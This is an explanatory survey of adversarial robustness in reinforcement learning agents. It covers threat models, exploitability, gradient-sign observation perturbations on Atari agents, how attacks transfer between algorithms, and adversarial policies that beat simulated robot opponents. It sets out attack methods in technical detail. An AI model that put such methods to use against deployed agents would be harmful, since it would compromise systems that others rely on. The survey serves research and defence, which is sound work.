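# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents, and whether failures found in one agent recur in others

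## What does it mean for a trained agent to fail against an adversary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase its total reward. The method has produced agents that play Atari video games from the screen alone, control simulated robots, and beat the world's best Go players. Adversarial robustness is the study of how well such agents perform when someone chooses their inputs, opponent or surroundings to make them fail.

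Many trained agents perform badly against adversaries. An agent can play very well against ordinary opponents and still lose nearly every game to one built to beat it, even if that opponent otherwise plays badly. Researchers have documented such failures since 2017. Each failure raises the question of whether the flaw is specific to that agent or shared by a whole class of agents.

### Learning to play Pong

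Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the agent gets an observation, which in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent then picks an action, such as moving its paddle up. Winning a point brings a reward and conceding one brings a penalty. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, here a neural network.

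A good paddle move pays off only later, when the ball gets past the other side, so most algorithms also estimate the future. The value of a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ at each step:

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so training slightly favours the quicker win.

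Algorithms differ in which of these they learn. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a value-based method that estimates the value of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to more reward more likely. A3C does this with many copies of the agent learning in parallel, and uses a value estimate to steady the updates. TRPO limits how far the policy may move in one update, and PPO achieves much the same with less computation. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is a common choice for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. It trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), and adds a bonus to the reward for acting as randomly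 as the task allows.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play). Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then simulates continuations, and training brings the network's proposals closer to the search's choices. World-model agents, such as the Dreamer family, learn to predict how the environment will respond to their actions and use those predictions to choose what to do.

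### What the adversary can change, and what it can see

Whether an agent is robust depends on what the adversary is allowed to do, which researchers specify in a threat model. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the adversary normally works against a frozen copy of it. This resembles practice in safety-critical systems, where operators tend to validate a model and then leave it unchanged, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies* (2019).

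Most of the research has used a threat model in which the adversary alters the victim's observations. Huang and colleagues changed the pixels of the Pong screen just before they reached the policy, without changing the game itself. One of their perturbations in effect painted a fake ball below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball. Limiting the size of the change, for instance by letting no pixel shift by more than some small ε, often keeps it too faint for a person to notice.

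Altering what a victim observes requires real-time access to its sensors. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this assumption "highly impractical". Gleave and colleagues had already proposed an alternative in which the adversary is another player in a shared environment. The adversary can take only legal actions, so everything the victim sees really happened. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, but can't recolour chosen pixels in its camera or make a building disappear. A policy trained this way to beat a particular victim is called an adversarial policy.

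The adversary can also choose the environment. In one version, which *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, it picks physical parameters from a permitted range, typically once per episode. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) is stricter, allowing only fixed changes that could have come about in the original environment anyway. Changes of that kind can also appear with no attacker at all, because the place where an agent works is never quite the place where it trained. The designer's aim under this threat model has a compact form, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

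max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

Here J is the expected return, π is the policy and δ is the disturbance. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected return under its own worst-case disturbance.

Wu and colleagues also catalogue attacks that introduce faults by corrupting training itself, for example by tampering with rewards. The concern here is faults that ordinary training leaves behind. Under any of the threat models, an agent's mistakes compound because a bad move changes every situation it meets afterwards, whereas a classifier that misreads an image gets only that one answer wrong.

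Adversaries also differ in how much access they have to the victim. A white-box adversary has the victim's weights and can calculate which small change to an input does the most harm. A gray-box adversary can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see the weights. "Black-box" covers at least two different situations. The adversary of Gleave and colleagues could play against its victim as often as it liked and watch the actions. Huang and colleagues studied an adversary that could not query its victim, so it had to train a substitute agent and build the attack against that. Such an attack succeeds only if it transfers from the substitute to the victim.

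### Exploitability, worked in rock-paper-scissors

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is an exact measure of how badly a policy can fail. The best response to a policy π is whichever policy σ scores highest against it. The game value v is what the opponent would earn if both sides played optimally. Exploitability is the gap between the two:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

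where u(σ, π) is the average amount σ wins from π. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Take a victim that plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%.

| Opponent | Against rock (0.5) | Against paper (0.3) | Against scissors (0.2) | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Always paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
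| Always scissors | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

"Always paper" is the best response. Mixing moves can't improve on it, because the score of a mixture is an average of the rows. The victim's exploitability is therefore 0.3. (Some papers report NashConv, the sum of both players' figures. *StratFormer* (2026), on poker agents, halves it to get back to a number per player.)

A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero and is the game's Nash equilibrium, which some training methods aim for directly. As *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains, this even mixture earns nothing on average against the lopsided victim, so it forgoes the 0.3 that the best response would earn. But the best response, "always paper", is highly exploitable because it loses every game to "always scissors".

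The victim beats "always scissors" by 0.2 a game. So the victim beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats the victim. These results are non-transitive, so no ranking of the three is consistent with all of them. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f and the result between agents v and w is f(v) − f(w). They proved that any game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play works well on the transitive part, where an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without improving overall.

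*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argued that real games become more transitive as the players get better, which made Go look safer from adversaries. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beats a superhuman Go program but loses to amateurs, whom the program can beat. They treat this cycle as the mark of a real exploit, because an adversary that won by being the stronger player would not have revealed a particular weakness in the victim.

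### Why a good average says little about the worst case

An agent's average score depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim meets 99 players who always choose scissors for every one who always chooses paper. It wins 0.195 a game on average and looks strong. An adversary would always choose paper, lowering the average to −0.3. Similarly, a blunder that ordinary opponents trigger once in 100,000 games barely affects the win rate, but an opponent who knows how to trigger it can do so every time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) made this argument against standard testing, which finds rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety.

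*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures the gap in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to solve exactly. The trained agent lost 0.72 chips a game to a program that approximates the equilibrium, which is a poor result but not a collapse. Its exploitability was about 2.39 chips a game, compared with 2.37 for an agent that acts at random, so by this measure the trained agent was very slightly worse than the random one.

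Nobody can calculate an agent's exact exploitability in Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states. Researchers can instead hold the victim agent's policy fixed, so that its moves become part of the environment and the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. They can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a good response. Any adversary they find gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Finding none is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

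Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between agents at the top of its range. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess agent with one fatal line of play is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues likewise track how much compute the adversary uses as well as its win rate.

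### When a failure turns up in another agent

Transfer means that an attack succeeds, or a failure recurs, in an agent other than the one where researchers found it. Transfer is more impressive when the two agents differ more.

The most similar agent to the one attacked is one trained with the same algorithm, network design and game but different random starting weights. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made for one agent also harmed the performance of agents like this, though less than they harmed the original. Changing the learning algorithm weakened the effect further, but the damage was still significant in most of their games. Transfer between algorithms can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies for a simulated hopping robot. Of the adversarial states found for the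 PPO policy, 98% also worked on a policy trained with A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked on the PPO policy.

A change of architecture replaces the design of the agent's network. Many game-playing agents use convolutional networks, which process a board or screen by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant parts directly. If a failure persists after a switch from a convolutional network to a transformer, the convolutional design can't be the cause.

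The other agent may instead be a defended version of the first, after training meant to remove the weakness. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) built attacks from recordings of undefended controllers and used them against defended controllers for the same task. The attacks outperformed matched random perturbations in 40 of 54 comparisons. That work did not test transfer to another task, which is the most distant kind of transfer and has the least evidence. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) studies transfer between tasks for defences rather than attacks, examining whether resistance that robot policies learned on some tasks can protect them on others.

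In each of these comparisons, "it transferred" can mean either that the attack works on the new agent unchanged, which is called zero-shot transfer, or that the old attack fails but a new one, fitted to the new agent, exploits the same weakness. Success rates for the two can differ greatly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), an existing Go attack won 2.5% of games against a program with a transformer network, which on its own would suggest that the new design was nearly immune. After retraining, the attack won 78%, even though the program searched far deeper in the second test.

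*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* tests robot policies against adversarial image patches placed in the view of the robot's two cameras. A patch made for one policy can fail on another because of a mismatch, even if the second policy isn't robust, so the researchers optimised new patches against each policy they tested. On one set of tasks, the robot still succeeded 81.2% of the time with their method for transferring the defence, compared with 61.4% for a simpler method that averages what was learned from the source tasks.

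A successful new attack does not necessarily exploit the old weakness. Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner until it could withstand its adversary, then trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary also won, but by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had made the runner fall without touching it. In the Go case, both versions of the attack win by luring the program into forming a ring of stones whose danger it misjudges, which is the reason to say that the two programs share a weakness.

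## Do small input changes that fool one agent also fool agents trained by other algorithms?

Researchers can test transfer most directly with altered inputs, because they can compute a perturbation for one agent and apply the same one to another. These perturbations usually harm agents trained by other algorithms too, but less than the agent they were computed for. How much less harm they do depends heavily on the game or robot, and on whether the attack spreads its change over every pixel or concentrates it on a few.

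### How the gradient-sign attack works

Many of the experiments use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that researchers developed for image classifiers and Huang and colleagues applied to policies. It takes four steps for each observation:

1. Run the policy network on the observation x and note which action it rates highest.
2. Treat that action as the correct answer, and define a loss J that grows as the network gives the action less probability.
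3. Calculate the gradient of J with respect to every pixel, meaning how much J would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises J.

In symbols, the altered observation is x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). The calculation doesn't involve the reward. It assumes the victim plays well, so pushing it away from its top-rated action is likely to hurt its performance. Attacking a DQN agent takes an extra step, because the agent picks the action with the highest value and the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues turned the values into probabilities when computing the attack and left the agent itself unchanged.

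A linear agent shows how tiny input changes can change an agent's action. Suppose its input is four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1, and it scores "up" and "down" by taking a weighted sum of these values, with separate weights for each action. The two actions' weights differ by 0.001 per pixel on average, ignoring signs. If an adversary moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favours "down", the difference between the scores shifts by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.28. An agent that had scored "up" 0.2 higher than "down" now moves down, although each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range.

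Random noise of the same size shifts the preference far less, because most of its effects cancel. If every weight difference is exactly 0.001, moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the preference by only 0.0017, or 168 times less. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. By this argument, an agent that sees images is much more vulnerable than one that reads eight sensors, where the ratio is below 3.

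FGSM treats a deep network as linear near the current input. Huang and colleagues explain its success by noting that deep networks, though nonlinear, often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent's play, while FGSM perturbations of 0.001 ruined it.

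### Four Atari games and three learning algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each pairing of game and algorithm they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one agent good enough to use. Each reported score is an average over ten games.

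They also tried different limits on the perturbation. The version above caps the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Capping the total change over all pixels instead (the ℓ1 norm) lets the adversary concentrate the change on the pixels that matter most. With ε at 0.001, the total allowed change is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. An attack of this kind produced the fake ball in Pong. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes and falls between the two.

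The attack worked on every game and every algorithm when the attacker had full access to the victim. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. That is smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image (about 0.004), so rounding would erase it. Only an adversary who can alter the numbers just before they enter the network could use it. The ℓ1 attacks did the most damage for a given ε, but they are visible.

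Huang and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C agents, particularly to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They didn't say which of the other two was more robust. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a different attack on five Atari games and also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents, except in Pong. Because the two studies got different results for Pong, the ranking of algorithms seems to depend on the attack even within one game. Lin and colleagues suggest that A3C agents may be more robust because they are better players.

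Perturbations were somewhat less effective when transferred to an agent from another training run, and less effective still when transferred to an agent trained by another algorithm. Huang and colleagues plot these losses for each game but give no overall percentage. The exception was ℓ1 perturbations, which for most games and algorithms were nearly as damaging when made on an agent trained by another algorithm as when made on the victim itself. This makes sense if ℓ1 attacks change what the screen depicts, since a fake ball should mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball.

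All these agents had the same network design and received the same processed screens, so the learning algorithm was almost the only difference between them.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained a second DQN with a similar network on the same recorded experience as the first. More than 70% of the perturbations made for the first also affected the second, though this is close to the easiest possible case for transfer. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* reports that transfer between algorithms varied greatly between simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, at least 78% of the adversarial states found for a policy trained with DDPG worked on every other policy tested. Transfer was generally weaker on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where the adversarial states found for a SAC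 policy transferred poorly to all the others.

An adversary can recover some of the effectiveness that attacks lose between algorithms by imitating the victim's training. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) identified which algorithm had produced a black-box agent, then used it to train a replica. Perturbations made on the replica transferred to the victim significantly better than perturbations made on agents trained with other algorithms. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on strategy games in which attacks built for a DQN agent stayed effective against A2C and PPO agents. Attacks built for an A2C agent also transferred, but the adversary had to attack more often.

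### Choosing the moment, and learning to attack

An agent makes a long series of decisions, and most of them matter little. In Pong, for example, briefly moving the paddle the wrong way makes no difference when the ball is far away. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. For an A3C agent, they measured this preference as the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities, and attacked whenever the gap passed a threshold. On average, perturbing 25% of the time steps did as much damage as perturbing all of them.

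Kos and Song instead used the victim's value estimate to attack only when the agent was close to winning a point. About 120 perturbations per game timed this way did much more damage than about 125 applied every ten frames. They also tried computing a perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, an early sign that a perturbation can work on more than one screen.

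An adversary can also steer the victim towards a chosen situation. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" uses a video-prediction model to forecast the screens that would follow different action sequences. A planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the target, and the attack perturbs each screen so that the victim takes the planned action. The attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

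Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define such attacks formally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ. Their state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states the adversary may show the agent instead. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s) and the agent acts on it, but the environment still transitions from the true state s.

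As with an opponent in Go, finding the worst adversary for a fixed victim is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Designing a policy to withstand its worst adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, there may be no policy that does best in every state against its own worst adversary, and a policy with some randomness can beat every deterministic one.

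They also proved a limit on the damage. The worst-case loss is at most α times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward, ignoring sign)

The limit is loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 200 in total. The limit is therefore lower than this maximum loss only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

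The same work lets us compare two algorithms, PPO and DDPG, under the same attacks and limits. Agents trained with each algorithm controlled two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

| Robot | Algorithm | Normal reward | Reward under the strongest attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 733 | 77% |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 | 606 | 82% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 80% |
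| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 | 790 | 58% |

PPO lost slightly less than DDPG on Hopper and considerably more on Walker2d, although the DDPG agent was much weaker there to begin with.

Much of the same team then trained adversaries by reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Training this kind of adversary requires only running the victim and observing its reward, not access to its gradients, so the same method works whatever algorithm trained the victim. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack had made the agents stop moving and earn less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction and collect large negative rewards.

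Learning a separate change for every input is hard when there are many inputs. Later learned attackers, such as PA-AD by Sun and colleagues (2022), avoid this by working in a space with fewer dimensions than the observation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) borrows this idea to train a robust policy for Ant.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that an agent without a neural network can have this weakness. In a small grid world with a goal and several traps, they computed the best policy exactly and stored it as a table. They then let an adversary misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring square. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached the goal. The policy itself took routes on which an error of one square could lead it into a trap, so better perception would not have helped.

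### One perturbation for many states, games and agents

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a single perturbation can affect Atari agents across game sessions and across games. The agents were trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen screen, then added it unchanged to every screen of a different session of the same game or another one. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

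Two methods were used to compute the input changes. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a worse action. The elastic-net method adds a penalty that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. In the results below, 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action at every step.

| Game under attack | Random noise | Elastic-net, same game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Elastic-net, another game | Carlini–Wagner, another game |
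|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The elastic-net perturbations carried over to other screens in every game, and to other games. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were much less consistent. Between games, they had no more effect than random noise in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, but a nearly total effect in Road Runner and Pong. Whether games appear to share a weakness therefore depends a good deal on the method used to compute the perturbations.

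A fixed perturbation can even do more harm than one recomputed for every screen. In James Bond, a recomputed elastic-net perturbation scored 0.10, against 0.61 for the fixed one. The recomputed perturbation caused a different mistake each time, while the fixed one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

Korkmaz also applied perturbations from ordinary double DQN agents to agents trained with a variant meant to resist attacks. Perturbations from the same game scored 1.00 in Pong, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 0.40 in Road Runner, compared with at most 0.06 for random noise. Perturbations from another game scored between 0.24 and 0.66. Korkmaz describes this as transfer across algorithms, but both methods are forms of DQN, so they differ much less than DQN and TRPO, which Huang and colleagues tested.

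### Newer agents under the same attacks

The Atari agents of 2017 chose each action from the last four screens. World-model agents also carry a memory from step to step, which gives a perturbation more ways to do harm. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated robot tasks, with full access to their networks. They designed some attacks to change the agent's action or make it more random, and others to lower its estimate of future reward, distort its memory, or make its predictions differ from what it saw.

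On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, averaged 82% of the maximum score across perturbation sizes under random noise, and 35% under the attack on its value estimate. This attack was the most damaging in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and the attack that made actions more random was in another 28.

Memory also changes how the timing of an attack affects an agent. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 of the maximum when *ARB4WM* perturbed every frame, 0.75 when it perturbed only the first half of the episode, and 0.81 when it perturbed only the second half. These averages include random noise alongside the five attacks. Early damage therefore seems to persist after the attack stops. Perturbing every fourth frame had little effect, and the agent still averaged 0.94. Lin and colleagues also attacked a quarter of the steps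 and did as much damage as a continuous attack, but they chose which steps to attack and their agents were simpler.

The transfer test in *ARB4WM* covers only one task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Perturbations made on one agent, Dreamer-InfoNCE, lowered the scores of the other three by about 0.76 of the maximum score, while perturbations made on the original Dreamer lowered the others' scores by about 0.55. Attacks on the value estimate and on the randomness of actions transferred best, and attacks on the consistency of the agent's predictions transferred worst. The result extends transfer to a new family of agents, but the four agents tested are closely related. They all process observations in the same way and differ mainly in how training shapes their internal representations.

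*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), another benchmark from June 2026, compares algorithms that differ more. It attacked DQN, PPO and SAC agents directly and did not test whether attacks transfer between them. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task with eight input values, the DQN agent kept 79% of its normal score under the gradient-sign attack and 85% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten smaller steps. The SAC agent kept 97% under the gradient-sign attack but only 59% under PGD. Testing with the gradient-sign attack alone would therefore have made SAC look much safer than DQN.

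We can't tell from these figures which algorithm is more robust, because the DQN and SAC agents played different versions of the task and Mohan and colleagues used different norms to limit the perturbations. The benchmark also has only one trained agent for each algorithm and task version. The PPO agent often scored better under attack than without it, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to how badly it played without an attack.

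In their simulated highway-driving task, the same attacks barely affected any of the three agents. The PPO agent kept exactly 100% of its score under every attack, even behind an input filter that reduced the SAC agent's score by more than 80%. A policy that hardly depends on its input would give the same result, so a perfect robustness score isn't necessarily a good sign. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark covers 273 perturbation settings, also found that rankings depend on the task and the perturbation.

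### Why do the perturbations transfer?

Korkmaz explains transfer by shared input features, an idea from research on image classifiers. Observations contain cues that help an agent score but that a tiny change can flip. Because the cues are useful, different algorithms will all learn to use them, and a perturbation that flips one will mislead every agent that relies on it. This explanation fits both the consistent push towards one action in James Bond and the easy transfer of ℓ1 perturbations between algorithms in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

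A different explanation is that agents trained on the same task tend to learn similar behaviour, so the same confusion harms the performance of all of them. The grid-world agent had no learned features, yet any agent that took the same routes would have had the same weakness. The differences between Ant and HalfCheetah, and between landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway, also suggest that the task matters at least as much as the algorithm.

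Transfer between games helps to separate the two explanations. If transfer came only from learning the same task, a perturbation made for one Atari game should do no more harm in another than random noise does. The elastic-net perturbations did far more harm than noise in all six games, which favours shared features. Korkmaz concludes that the features belong to the Atari environments, and reports similar results for variants of DQN with different network designs. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later described the finding as a sign that policies learn an approximately linear structure, which would make them resemble the linear agent above. But the agents also had closely related training methods and the same kind of screen input, and either similarity could produce the same pattern.

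Neither explanation accounts for why attacks weaken when only the algorithm changes. Huang and colleagues kept the game, the screens and the network design the same, and perturbations still transferred less well between algorithms than between training runs of the same algorithm. Part of each weakness must therefore come from how the agent learned. Training agents on the same game from different inputs, some from pixels and others from object positions, would help separate the remaining causes. If both kinds of agent made the same harmful confusions, the task would be the more likely source.

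## How can an opponent beat a trained agent without playing well?

An opponent can change what a victim sees by moving its own body, even though it can't edit the victim's observations directly. Gleave and colleagues tested whether this was enough to defeat agents that had trained by self-play for hundreds of millions of time steps. It often was in simulated robot games, and in two of the games the winning adversary never stood up.

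### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

What happens next in a two-player game depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. While the victim is still learning, its choice of b keeps shifting. Once its policy π_v is frozen, that policy is just another fixed rule of the environment, and the probability of reaching state s′ after the adversary's action a is

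T_adv(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π_v(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T gives the probabilities in the original game. Suppose a blocker raises an arm, and a runner who sees this swerves 30% of the time and otherwise keeps straight on. If the runner falls in half of the swerves and in 10% of the straight runs, raising an arm causes a fall with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.22. The blocker doesn't need to know anything about swerving. It only needs to find out, by trying, how often raising an arm works. Even an adversary that knew the game's physics perfectly would have to learn this way, because the victim's policy is hidden.

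The reduction to a one-player problem also works when the attacker controls the opponent only part of the time. If the attacker picks the opponent's action 20% of the time and the opponent plays normally otherwise, the normal play becomes part of the environment too. An attacker with full control can do at least as well, since it could imitate this mixture, but the partial attacker's behaviour would look more ordinary.

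### Robots that fall over and win

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Kick and Defend, two humanoid robots hold a penalty shootout. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids try to knock each other over on a round arena, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

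An OpenAI team had trained the victims in pairs, each against random past versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary was rewarded only at the end of a game, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or draw. They trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and kept the best.

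Gleave and colleagues give these win rates against the median victim in each game:

| Game | Adversary's role | Normal opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Goalie | 80% | 93% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

The attack succeeds most clearly in You Shall Not Pass. The blocker collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner falls over even though it could simply run past. The goalie also wriggles on the ground without trying to block the ball, but a normal goalie already won 80% of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

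In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre. It won 87% of games against one victim, which usually fell over while trying to tackle it. It won only 63% and 44% against the other two victims, and a normal opponent did better against both.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse these victims, using one opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. These opponents won 30% to 50% of the shootouts, which suggests that the kickers were unreliable anyway, but less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The runner could therefore cope with odd opponents in general, and the adversary had found a more specific weakness.

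The adversaries' roles also made winning easier. A goalie wins if the kicker never scores, and a blocker wins if the runner never arrives, so making the victim malfunction is enough. A kicker still has to score after disabling the goalie. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that the team had less success with a kicker as the adversary in early experiments and hadn't retried it after improving the method. The results are therefore strongest for games in which one side wins by default.

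### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The blocker never touches the runner, so it can only affect the runner through what the runner observes. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the opponent's joint positions in the victim's input with constant values typical of the start of a game. They left the victim's network unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
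|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blindfolding the runner made it play worse against a normal blocker, as one would expect, but the adversary could then almost never beat it. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having more information, so the runner must have been making bad use of what it saw. The policies also form a loop. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary.

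Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test with the same attack. Blindfolding the victim raised the share of games it won or drew from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. The explanation fits the two games in which the adversary lies on the ground much better than it fits sumo.

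Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' policy networks over 20,000 time steps against each opponent, and fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent produced. Under this model, the activations produced by the adversary were the least likely. Those produced by random opponents were almost as unlikely, yet random opponents hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore can't be enough to cause the failure, though they may accompany it.

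Gleave told Filan his best guess was that self-play taught the victims to react to useful cues without limiting how strongly they reacted. A kicker might learn to step away from the side a goalie is leaning towards. A goalie with its limbs at extreme angles would exaggerate that cue, and the kicker could react so strongly that it lost its balance. No experiment had confirmed this. The victims kept their footing when the OpenAI team pushed them with random forces, so they weren't fragile in every way.

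### How much of the view must the adversary control?

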